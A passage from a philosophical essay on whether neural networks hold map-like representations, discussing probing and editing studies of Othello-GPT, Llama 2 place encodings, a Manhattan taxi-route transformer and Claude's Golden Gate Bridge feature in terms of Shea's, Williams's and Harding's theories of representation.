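It is harder to say whether tracking such a position counts as off-line use. Off-line use is usually defined as using a representation without causal contact with what it represents. Othello-GPT meets this definition too easily, because nothing has causal contact with an abstract object such as a board position or a number. The network is more like a ship's navigator who can't see land and works out where she is from the ship's speed and heading. She has no contact with the coast, but she keeps getting clues about where she is now. Each new move similarly gives the network a clue about how the position has changed. A walker who plans tomorrow's route at home does something more, because she uses the map for a place where she isn't.

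In a game, the equivalent would be to use vehicles for a position that hasn't arisen yet. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report something close to this in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela's activations represent the best moves of future turns, and in certain positions its output depends on these representations. Leela receives the current position, with each square treated like a token, and has to play well, whereas Othello-GPT only has to name legal moves, which requires no looking ahead.

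### Sixty-four sensors

Each vehicle in Othello-GPT meets Dretske's conditions for having the function of indicating. When the activations for D3 encode "mine", the player to move nearly always owns the disc on D3, and training favoured this connection because it helped the network predict legal moves. Some of these vehicles are very simple detectors. A square fills when its name appears in the list of moves and never empties again, so D3 is empty as long as its name has not appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that after the first round of attention, a probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy.

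A hotel's fire system illustrates how 64 detectors could be enough. Each of the hotel's 64 rooms has a smoke sensor, and a control panel unlocks a particular fire door when the sensors in certain rooms trip together. The panel's responses suit the hotel's layout because the engineer who wired it had a floor plan. But nothing about the sensors themselves corresponds to the layout, and the engineer could swap any two of them as long as he moved their wires too. Othello-GPT might work the same way, with training setting the connections instead of an engineer.

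The editing experiments fit this account. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several squares at once by adding the separate changes together, and the errors stayed near zero, as they would with independent detectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such experiments to confirm that the representation of the position plays a causal role in predicting moves. The experiments do support that claim, but detectors can also play this causal role.

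All 64 representational vehicles, one for each square, are present together in one activation vector, as the parts of a map are on paper. This favours the view that the network has a model of the board.

The effect of each part also depends on the others. Here are four versions of the row from the earlier example, supposing that A3 and B3 are empty:

| C3 | D3 | E3 | Can the player to move capture along the row by playing F3? |
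|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Yours | Yours | Yes |
| Mine | Mine | Yours | Yes |
| Yours | Yours | Yours | No |
| Yours | Mine | Yours | Yes |

Changing D3 from "yours" to "mine" makes F3 legal if C3 is yours, but makes no difference if C3 is mine. So the vehicle for D3 has no fixed effect, just as the position for 5 had none in the network that added numbers.

But the hotel's panel also combines its inputs, and a unit can become active when three particular sensors trip without comparing them. The panel has no component that treats "next to" or "in line with" the same way wherever on the floor plan the relation holds, so it doesn't meet Shea's requirement that processing be *systematically* sensitive to a relation between vehicles. In Othello-GPT, relations among the activations could carry the layout of the board, or the layout could exist only in the weights of later layers, with separate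 weights for each group of squares.

### Similar directions for neighbouring squares

Beckmann and Queloz cite preliminary evidence that Othello-GPT's activations mirror the layout of the board. They point out that the model could instead have scattered the directions for its squares at random and kept track of the layout with additional machinery, much as a conventional program might store neighbouring squares at unrelated addresses in memory.

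The first evidence was a plot by Li and colleagues. They reduced the weights of each of the 64 probes to a point and drew lines between the points for neighbouring squares. The result somewhat resembled the grid of the board. An untrained network produced a more jumbled grid, so some of the pattern doesn't depend on what the network learned.

Lee and colleagues measured the resemblance with a more structured probe. Ordinary linear probes for the position use 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Their probe instead gives each square a vector **r** of 52 numbers and each state a vector **f** of two numbers. It converts the network's activations into a table B with 52 rows and two columns, and scores each combination with

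score = **r** · B · **f**

which multiplies every entry of the table by the matching number from each vector and adds the results. This probe had only 58% as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary ones and was still 99% accurate.

The 64 square vectors reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors most similar to a given square's vector belonged to its true neighbours, and most of the rest belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. This structure might come from the probe or from the positions that arise in Othello, so Lee and colleagues also trained the probe on artificial activations, which encoded real positions using a random direction for each combination of square and state. The 54% figure fell to 24% for these activations and to 3% for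 boards with randomly coloured squares.

This is good evidence for a loose structural correspondence. It doesn't show that the network exploits the correspondence, because the edits changed the state of a square but not the relations between square vectors. Lee and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the network itself uses separate vectors for squares and states. A capture changes several discs in a row, so neighbouring squares tend to change together. Li and colleagues suggest that the grid in their plot may reflect such correlations. If so, the similar directions could be a by-product, as the circle of weekdays may be in GPT-2.

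### A thousand local rules

The player captures along a line if there is an empty square at one end, one of her own discs at the other, and only opposing discs between them. Each choice of the two ends gives one pattern. In a row of eight, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to choose an empty square and a far end, but the two are adjacent in 14 of these, which leaves 42. The eight rows and eight columns therefore have 672 patterns, and the diagonals add 364, for a total of 1,036.

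Researchers who studied Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it identifies legal moves with something more like a lookup table than a general rule. A programmer would write one rule that steps along a line from the empty square until it reaches something other than an opposing disc. The researchers instead found units that are active when the position contains a pattern that makes one particular move legal. In three of the later layers alone, such units picked out 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly. Silencing one of them usually made that move slightly less probable and left the other moves nearly unchanged, although similar units in the final layer had the opposite effect.

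The network also seems to use local rules to work out the position. One unit in an early layer becomes active when a player has just put a disc on A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning that they belong to the opponent of the player next to move. The rule applies only to those squares. It is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned the discs, and later layers have to correct it. Cao and colleagues describe the unit as part of a circuit for the rule about trapping discs. The researchers' best guess was that the network is a "bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it also learned a single compact procedure.

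Late in the game, the network may not need the whole position to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it increasingly often determines them at an earlier layer than the one where probes first read every square correctly. Most squares are full by then, and an empty square is more likely to be legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. But the network still uses its representation of the position, perhaps to refine an answer it reached by another route. Editing that representation in late games had the intended effect, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988 without the edits.

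Local rules may suit this kind of network. A person following a game updates the position after each move, but a transformer can't use its completed representation of one position to compute the next within the same layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game this way would take one layer per move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. Even a general rule would have to run separately for each square.

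Each of these units responds to several vehicles together, but always to the same few squares. The activations for C3, D3, E3 and F3 need not show that these squares lie in a line, because the line exists in the weights that connect them to one unit. Similarly, the lookup program stored a distance for each pair of towns and gave the right answers without comparing any codes.

A defender of the map could reply that a rat's map also depends on wiring, because co-activation depends on the connections between place cells. But on the usual account of the rat, one process runs along all these connections and treats them alike, so a new place needs only links to its neighbours to become available for any route. By contrast, if Othello-GPT works entirely by local rules, adding a ninth row to the board would require new rules for every pattern that includes a square in that row.

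### Positions and legal moves

A network made of local rules might still behave as if it represented the board position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* without looking at activations, on the idea that how a model extrapolates from a few examples reveals what it has learned. For a game like Othello, they give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model further on a small set of labelled games, and have it label others. They repeat this with many sets of labels.

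Suppose games 1 and 2 reach the same position through different orders of moves, while game 3 reaches a different one. A model that extrapolates from positions always gives games 1 and 2 the same label. Game 3 matches them only about half the time, because the labels are random. Vafa and colleagues measure how often games with the same position get the same label, and how often games with different positions get different labels. They need both measures because a model that labelled every game 0 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

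One study tested models trained on planetary orbits, simple lattice problems and Othello. In each domain, a model could be very good at its original task and show only a weak tendency to extrapolate from the underlying state. The orbit model predicted where planets would go, but after further training to predict forces, its predictions implied a law of gravity that looked nothing like Newton's. The Othello models tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves, so they would tend to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same moves, even when the discs were in different places.

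The finding is consistent with the probe results, because the activations can contain the whole position even if further training relies mainly on the information closest to the output. Legality is easy to find in the activations. In the probes that Cao and colleagues trained, the directions for legal and illegal moves were almost opposite, with a cosine of −0.83. But the finding is evidence against the idea that the network has a general-purpose model of the board, because its representation of the position seems much less useful for other tasks than for predicting moves.

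The training data matter too. In 2024, Vafa and others compared a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games with one trained on 20 million synthetic games. As Cao and colleagues summarise the results, the championship version would predict a move after one list of moves and reject it after another that led to the same position. When even a small fraction of its moves were replaced with other legal moves, most of the games it produced were invalid. The synthetic version didn't have these problems.

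### Testing whether the relations matter

Researchers could test whether the network uses the similarity between the directions for neighbouring squares, as they could for the angle between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco directions. They would make the directions for neighbouring squares no more alike than those for distant ones, and adjust the later weights to compensate. As a control, they would rotate all the directions together. If the network predicted legal moves less well after the first change but not after the control, the similarity would be part of how it works. The local rules suggest that it would predict equally well after either change, since a unit that takes input from four squares through four sets of weights doesn't depend on how alike their directions are.

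But the network might respond to lines on the board in some way that doesn't involve similar directions. A second experiment would test for this with a pattern such as "C3 mine, D3 and E3 yours, F3 empty". Researchers would train a new network only on games in which this pattern never came up. If they left out only the games in which someone played F3, the network could learn that the move is illegal. They would then test the network on positions where this pattern is the only thing that makes F3 legal. A network with one rule for all lines should predict F3, just as the subtractor could give distances to a fifth town as soon as it had the town's code, while a network with a separate rule for each pattern would have no rule for this one. Removing every game that opened with C5 didn't test this, since the remaining games presumably contained captures along every line.

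None of the Othello studies above ran either experiment. The most direct evidence so far is the unit for A4. Its rule doesn't carry over to other squares, which suggests that the network would fail the second test.

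## Encodings of place in language models

Unlike positions in Othello, which exist only under the rules of a game, cities have real locations, and people have written a great deal about them. A language model trained on that writing might encode where the cities are. But the model receives only text, so a pattern in its activations could match the map of the world merely because patterns in the text do.

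### Reading coordinates from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from existing language models, mainly Meta's Llama 2. They trained only the probes, though some later accounts, including Williams's, describe them as training the language models.

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of place names with coordinates, covering 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. Three more lists paired names with dates. They ran each name through a model, saved the activation vector at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. They scored the probe on names they had not used to fit it. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions capture. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always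 guessing the average.

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped, so a later layer could read most of the location information with a weighted sum. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe much less accurate.

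Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed smaller models for the locations of cities in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) and found only limited geographical information. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to the models' small size, since the largest had 345 million weights.

### Leaving a country out

A probe could produce a good world map from a model that doesn't encode one. Suppose the model has one direction for each country that is active when a name belongs to that country. A latitude probe that gave Japan's direction a weight of 36 and Argentina's a weight of −38 would put every Japanese city at 36° north and every Argentine city at 38° south. The model would encode only which country each city is in, and the countries' locations would come from the coordinates researchers used to fit the probe.

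Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether models have only separate directions for each country by fitting probes without any places from one country and then predicting the places in it. If so, the probe would have no useful weight for the missing country. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. Leaving out a whole US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The effect was smaller for dates, where leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

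The probe tended to place countries left out of its training data in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own arrangement of places, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They admit that a hierarchy of membership features could have the same effect. A direction for East Asia, for example, would pull Japan towards Korea even if the training data included no Japanese cities.

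"Language Models Represent Space and Time" also reports single units whose activation tracks the location or date of whatever the text names. Setting one of these units to zero in the smallest Llama 2 model worsened its predictions most where the next word was "Europe", as in a passage on Mount Etna. Fixing a date-sensitive unit at different values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film or a book. The model therefore uses these units, but a detector for "somewhere in Europe" would also produce the Europe result.

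### The octopus and the telegraph

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't connect the text to what it is about. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns over time which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered coconuts and has no way of connecting the signal to them, so it seems unable to represent them.

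The objection is strongest if representing something depends on detecting it. People write about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about places that don't exist, so a word is a poor indicator of the thing it names. A structural correspondence seems to avoid this problem because it doesn't need contact with the thing, as in the example of the unlabelled dot on a map. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has replied to the octopus argument along these lines, and Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), take the Llama 2 maps to suggest that the model's representations "go beyond mere statistical associations".

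Williams thinks this inference is too quick, because the text has its own structure that matches the world. Writers presumably mention Lyon more often with Marseille than with Osaka. A model that tracked only which names occur together would then put Lyon nearer to Marseille, and it would match geography as a side effect of matching the text. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough positions from simple statistics of this kind, including one on the places in *The Lord of the Rings*.

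*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) measures how well word statistics capture the similarity between colours. It compares the activations of BERT and two similar models for colour words with a three-dimensional colour chart, on which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For 18 common colour words, the correlation between the similarity of the activations and the similarity of the colours, where 1 means complete agreement, was at most 0.26 for BERT. It was 0.17 for vectors built from counts of neighbouring words and 0.23 for an older kind of word vector.

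Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the activations to positions on the chart, and subtracted the score that the same method achieved with shuffled colours. The resulting score was at most 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, another of the models, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the word statistics. They conclude that the large models encode colour markedly better than the simple methods do. In this second comparison, however, the word statistics alone achieve most of the match.

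### Sensitivity and success

Williams accepts that a structural correspondence can give a language model representations of real things if the model exploits it. He takes two tests for exploitation from Shea's account. Later processing must respond to the relation between activations (causal sensitivity), and the model must succeed because that relation matches this particular structure in the world (success relevance). Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

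For place encodings, the rival structure is the pattern of word use. This is much harder to rule out than asteroids, because it closely resembles geography and the model is mostly trained to predict words.

### One vector for many capitals

Some of the best evidence on sensitivity concerns capital cities. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov and colleagues reported that, with simple word vectors, subtracting "France" from "Paris" and adding "Italy" gives a result close to "Rome". In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked whether language models use similar arithmetic to answer questions.

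"Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic" converted the activations of GPT-2 Medium into words at each layer while the model answered a question about the capital of Poland. The leading word was "Poland" until layer 19, where the multi-layer perceptron added a vector that changed it to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed a string of unrelated words ending in "China" changed the leading word to "Beijing", although nothing in the string suggested capitals.

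One vector can lead from many countries to their capitals only if the step from country to capital is much the same for all of them. In a two-dimensional example, if Poland is at (1, 4) and Warsaw is at (3, 5), the step between them is (2, 1). If China is at (6, 2), the same step leads to (8, 3), which is correct if Beijing is there but not if it is at (8, 6).

The real model is far less regular. In the test with unrelated words, the added vector made the correct capital the top prediction in only 21.3% of cases, although it raised the capital's average rank from about 10th to 3rd. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to countries that the training text rarely mentions. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Results for capitals were weaker in the larger GPT-J. The mechanism also seems to work only for relations that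 pair each item with exactly one other, so it would not map a country to its official languages.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports some success with GPT-J. When researchers added a vector for the same relation while the model was continuing ordinary sentences, it continued one about visiting Belarus by mentioning Minsk.

Williams speculates that the model computes the step from France to Paris in an example earlier in the prompt and then applies it to Poland. A component that did this would respond to the relation between two vehicles, as the subtractor does. The experiment doesn't show that the model has such a component, because the researchers extracted a ready-made vector and nothing in the model had to compare two points. Like the bees in the painted garden, the model benefits when the steps line up but doesn't have to measure them.

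The relation between a country and its capital is also political, not spatial. A model could have the same offset from every country to its capital and still place Warsaw next to Beijing. Williams grants that sensitivity must be assessed separately for each relation, including distance.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news has not spread. A language model trained before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict how people would finish the sentence, since most would still write "Warsaw". Williams therefore argues that we have to decide what counts as success before we can say which correspondence explains it.

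He does this by looking at the process that gave the system its habits, as Shea does for animals. Selection preserved the frog's habit of snapping at small dark moving things because they were usually food, so a frog that swallows a moving lead pellet has made a mistake.

In *pretraining*, a language model predicts the next token of a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable, even when the text is false. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, a second network learns their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the model. Raters may mark an answer down because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pretraining succeeds when it produces probable text, whereas a model also trained on human feedback can have the additional task of giving true answers.

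A pretrained model could still represent the real world as a means to an end. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the actual capitals and then introduce errors. His claim is about what counts as success for the whole model, so it leaves open what the model uses to achieve that success.

Facts affect pretraining only through the text. People mostly write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital, but if we changed the fact and kept the text the same, the training would come out the same. By contrast, the frog's ancestors would have starved if flies had looked the same but had no nutrition. Williams's treatment of pretraining therefore survives the objection that facts shape pretraining too.

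His treatment of human feedback is weaker. Suppose the raters haven't heard about Kraków either. They will reward "Warsaw", just as pretraining did. If the fact changed but their beliefs didn't, the training would still be the same. So the argument that truth plays no role in pretraining seems to apply to human feedback too, which would leave the model with the task of saying what raters believe or like.

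He could reply that raters, unlike the next-token procedure, at least respond to what an answer means, and that they often check the facts. This difference supports his claim that feedback selects for meaning, but feedback selects for truth only to the extent that raters find out what is true. Feedback from the world would be closer to the frog's case, for example if training depended on whether travellers reached their destination by following the model's directions.

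Williams's account also makes content depend on history, which some will find odd. The machinery that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" probably forms during pretraining, and training on human feedback might not change it. On this view, the same machinery could contribute to predicting text in one model and to telling the truth in another. Dretske's account has a similar consequence because it depends on why some process recruited a state.

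### Moving cities towards and away from their coordinates

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the encoding of location affects what a model does. They studied DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, models with under 2 billion weights, and trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude. They then used a probe's error to change a city's activation in small steps, moving the probe's prediction towards or away from the true coordinates.

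In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving activations in earlier layers towards the city's true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and random changes had no effect. When the researchers moved Tokyo's activation towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The change therefore carries through GPT-Neo's own later layers in a sensible way, but the researchers had supplied the classifier, which was the consumer that acted on it.

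In the other test, GPT-Neo predicted the next word after a city's name and the phrase "is located in the country of", while Chen and colleagues altered the city's activation at layer 12. Moving the activation 80 steps away from the city's true coordinates cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving it 80 steps towards them raised accuracy by 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates helped little.

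The large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because eighty steps in a harmful direction may produce activations that the later layers cannot process properly. Chen and colleagues reported a useful control, a random change of the same size, for the classifier but not for the next-word test. The changes altered each city's own reading as well as its relations to other cities, so a model that used the activations as separate codes, like the lookup program, could give the same result.

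Williams also argues that the experiment should have measured whether the answers became less probable as text, rather than less accurate, since neither model was trained with human feedback. This would make little difference for most cities, because the true country is usually the probable one. His second criticism, that the experiment varied only the match with geography and never the match with word use, matters more.

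### A contest between two correspondences

Williams proposes varying the two matches separately to find out which one the model exploits. This extends the test of strengthening and weakening a correspondence to two rivals. Researchers would adjust the points in one layer to fit the real structure more closely, and in another run adjust them to fit word statistics more closely. If the first change improved the model's performance more, the model would be exploiting its match with the world. If the second did, the match with geography would be a side effect. The model's training history would determine how performance is measured, whereas the philosopher Jacqueline Harding would let researchers stipulate the task.

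The contest is possible only where the two structures differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". One adjustment would make the common step from country to capital lead from Australia to Canberra, and the other would make it lead to Sydney.

What should count as "the statistics" is less clear. After the words "the capital of Australia is", most texts presumably continue with "Canberra". A model that tracked this finer pattern would match the facts, even if everything in it concerned only words. The experiment can therefore rule out only the particular statistic researchers test, such as counts of which names occur together. A sceptic can always propose a richer statistic, and the richest will match the facts so closely that no adjustment can favour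 one over the other. The sceptic's model would then arrange places much as a map does, and the remaining dispute would be over what the arrangement is about.

In their colour study, Abdou and colleagues built explicit vectors from word counts, which researchers could use as the rival structure in such an experiment. Chen and colleagues provide a way to move activations towards a chosen target. Researchers would still need to make both adjustments to the same layer, at the same size, and compare the effects.

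### Good routes from a bad map

A language model for a small artificial world avoids some of these complications, because researchers know exactly what the world contains. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they treated as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each sequence began with an origin and a destination and continued with a compass direction for every turn. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. (A third learned from shortest routes on a slightly altered map.)

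The shortest-route model found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Nearly all of its predicted turns were legal, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why legal moves are a weak test. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

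They therefore tested whole continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the taxi can continue in the same ways, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after either route. On a scale where the true map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan.

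They also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones. This is the share of routes that remained valid:

| Share of turns replaced | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

Navigating ordinary routes almost perfectly is therefore poor evidence of an accurate map. The shortest-route model is like a traveller who knows to turn left at the church but gets lost when the road is closed. Success on a task is evidence that a model uses a map only if the task would be hard to do without one.

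### The map inside the taxi model

The test of continuations measures only outputs, so a model could score poorly because its map is bad or because it fails to use a good one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations and found that the random-walk model does have a good map. They took the average activation at each intersection, subtracted the overall average, and used the result as that intersection's direction. For 99.6% of the intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time.

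To check that the model uses the directions, the researchers chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination, but by different moves. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the direction of the second. In 200 test cases, the model then chose the right move for the second intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used random intersections.

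Beckmann and colleagues count this as exploitation in the sense that Shea and Williams require. The teleportation alone doesn't establish that, because a model that stored a list of the right moves for each intersection and destination would also pass. In a more direct test of relations, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew the most. The correct neighbour's direction grew the most for 76.6% of the streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The links between vehicles therefore match the links between intersections, much as co-activation among place cells matches nearness. A model could store each of these links separately, however, as Othello-GPT seems to store its rules.

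The shortest-route model, by contrast, really does have a poor map:

| Measure | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections that the activations identify at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly recovered from the activations | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Average error when steering by the "goal compass" | 25.8° | 18.1° |

The first row is not directly comparable with the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same kind of model. They used a different probe and counted positions along routes, whereas the table counts intersections, so frequently visited intersections weigh more heavily in their figure. The random-walk model is also much larger, but a model of the same size trained on the altered shortest routes did about as badly as the small one, so the training routes seem to matter more than model size.

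The last row is the encoding of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. It lies on a circle, like the encoding of the days of the week. When they set it to north, the random-walk model moved roughly north. When they removed it, the model's moves stayed legal, but it had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. The shortest-route model also has a working compass, which helps explain how it finds its way with such a poor map. Someone who knows roughly which way to head and has seen millions of good routes can do well until a detour takes her somewhere unfamiliar.

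A bearing is a relation between two places, so the compass is the strongest sign that the model uses relations and not just positions. The 4,580 intersections form about 21 million ordered pairs, far too many for each to have appeared often in training. The compass doesn't show how the model gets from two places to a bearing. Beckmann and colleagues found that a linear readout of the intersection directions predicts latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.988, but they say they haven't shown that the model uses these coordinates. The probes on Llama 2 don't show this either.

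The model has a good map but still produces some bad routes. It stores the directions for thousands of intersections in superposition, so they interfere with one another. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a move that is illegal where the taxi really is. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections that allow the same moves have similar directions. The angles between directions are therefore useful here, though they mainly match which turns are legal and, more weakly, distance.

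Two results support this diagnosis. Strengthening the correct position throughout the ride raised the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined from the test of continuations, including the 94 that failed it, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, had already changed the test routes so that they didn't require longer planning than the training routes, because errors on longer routes might come from planning rather than the map.

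The taxi model can't settle the question about word statistics because Vafa and colleagues generated its routes directly from the street map. The statistics of the routes therefore match the layout of the streets almost completely, and Williams's contest requires them to differ. In ordinary text, writers mention famous cities more than obscure ones, repeat each other's mistakes and connect places for reasons unrelated to distance. These distortions make Llama 2 harder to study than the taxi model, but they also create differences between word statistics and geography that researchers can test.

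## Whether a detector is representation enough

Researchers have found only a few structures in neural networks that are good candidates for maps. These include the circles that small networks rotate around to add numbers, the two lengths that Claude 3.5 Haiku compares to estimate the room left on a line, and the bearing that the taxi model steers by. Most reported features are more like the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to one thing and makes related words more likely. Ramsey would call it a relay. Several philosophers have proposed conditions for representation that a detector might meet. The bridge feature is useful for comparing these conditions because researchers know what activates it (text about the bridge in many languages, and pictures of it) and what happens when they amplify it.

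### Correlation that does a job

Shea's conditions for exploiting a structural correspondence belong to a broader theory, which is pluralist about where content comes from. Shea thinks that many representational explanations, though not all, have three ingredients:

1. Internal states stand in an exploitable relation to the world.
2. These states interact in internal processes, or algorithms.
3. Both serve some task or function.

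The relation between a representation and what it represents can be a structural correspondence, as with place cells, or a correlation, as with a smoke alarm's sensor. A correlation has to hold across a range of cases and for a single reason, which excludes coincidences. It also has to help explain how the system performs its task, and selection or learning has to have made the system perform that task robustly.

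The bridge entry has most of this. Its strong activations correlate with passages about the bridge in English, Greek and Chinese for a single reason, the passages' subject, and training made the model good at continuing such passages. There is less evidence that the correlation helps explain the model's success. Amplifying the entry showed that later layers respond to it, but Templeton and colleagues ran their removal experiments on other entries. Finding that removing this one made the model worse at questions about the bridge, and at little else, would supply the missing evidence.

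The requirement that states interact may also separate the bridge entry from a simple thermostat. The thermostat's strip has no other internal state to interact with. The model's later layers, however, have to combine the bridge entry with the information that the question is about colour in order to say what colour the bridge is. On this reading, Shea can agree with Ramsey about the strip without requiring a map. But a thermostat that averaged two sensors would presumably meet the requirement, which therefore excludes only the simplest devices.

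### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), states her criteria for a pattern of activations, which is the set of vectors that one part of a network produces across all the inputs in a task. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets three conditions:

1. *Information.* The pattern carries information about the property.
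2. *Use.* The system uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* One of the vectors could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition, and proposes a test for each.

Harding measures information by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the smoke alarm near the bathroom, the uncertainty about whether there is smoke on a given evening is 0.14 bits. Knowing whether the sensor has tripped reduces it to 0.05 bits on average. For a network, a probe that succeeds on held-out inputs is enough to show that a state carries information. The bridge entry passes this test easily, but so would many states that the network never uses.

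To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers erase that information, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model strongly favours "is" as the continuation of "the man with the children". Erasing whether the subject is singular should make "are" about as likely as "is". If the model switched to "was" instead, the researchers would have disturbed something else.

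It is difficult to leave everything else unchanged, as the worked example of a three-entry dictionary shows. The sentence about the bridge produced the activations (1.8, 2.5), and the bridge entry contributed (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this contribution leaves (0, 0.1), which also reduces the component along the San Francisco direction from 2.5 to 0.1. If the model then couldn't say which city the bridge is in, the smaller San Francisco component might be the cause. Moving the point to (0, 2.5) switches off the bridge entry and keeps the San Francisco component, but the component along the direction for bridges still falls from 1.8 to 0. No change can preserve both components, because in two dimensions they determine the point. A layer with thousands of dimensions leaves more room to preserve other properties, but Harding accepts that researchers can control for only a limited list of them,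 and only approximately.

The test for misrepresentation requires a case where the model makes a mistake. Suppose a photograph of a similar bridge in Lisbon strongly activates the entry, and the model replies that the bridge is in San Francisco. If turning the entry down produces a better answer, the entry had misrepresented the photograph. None of the bridge experiments described earlier included this test.

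The same kind of experiment could show whether the entry's weak activations on other landmarks are errors. If the model's answers about Alcatraz improve when researchers set those activations to zero, they are errors. If the answers get worse, the activations carry information the network uses, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow a label.

### Reaching the bridge through text

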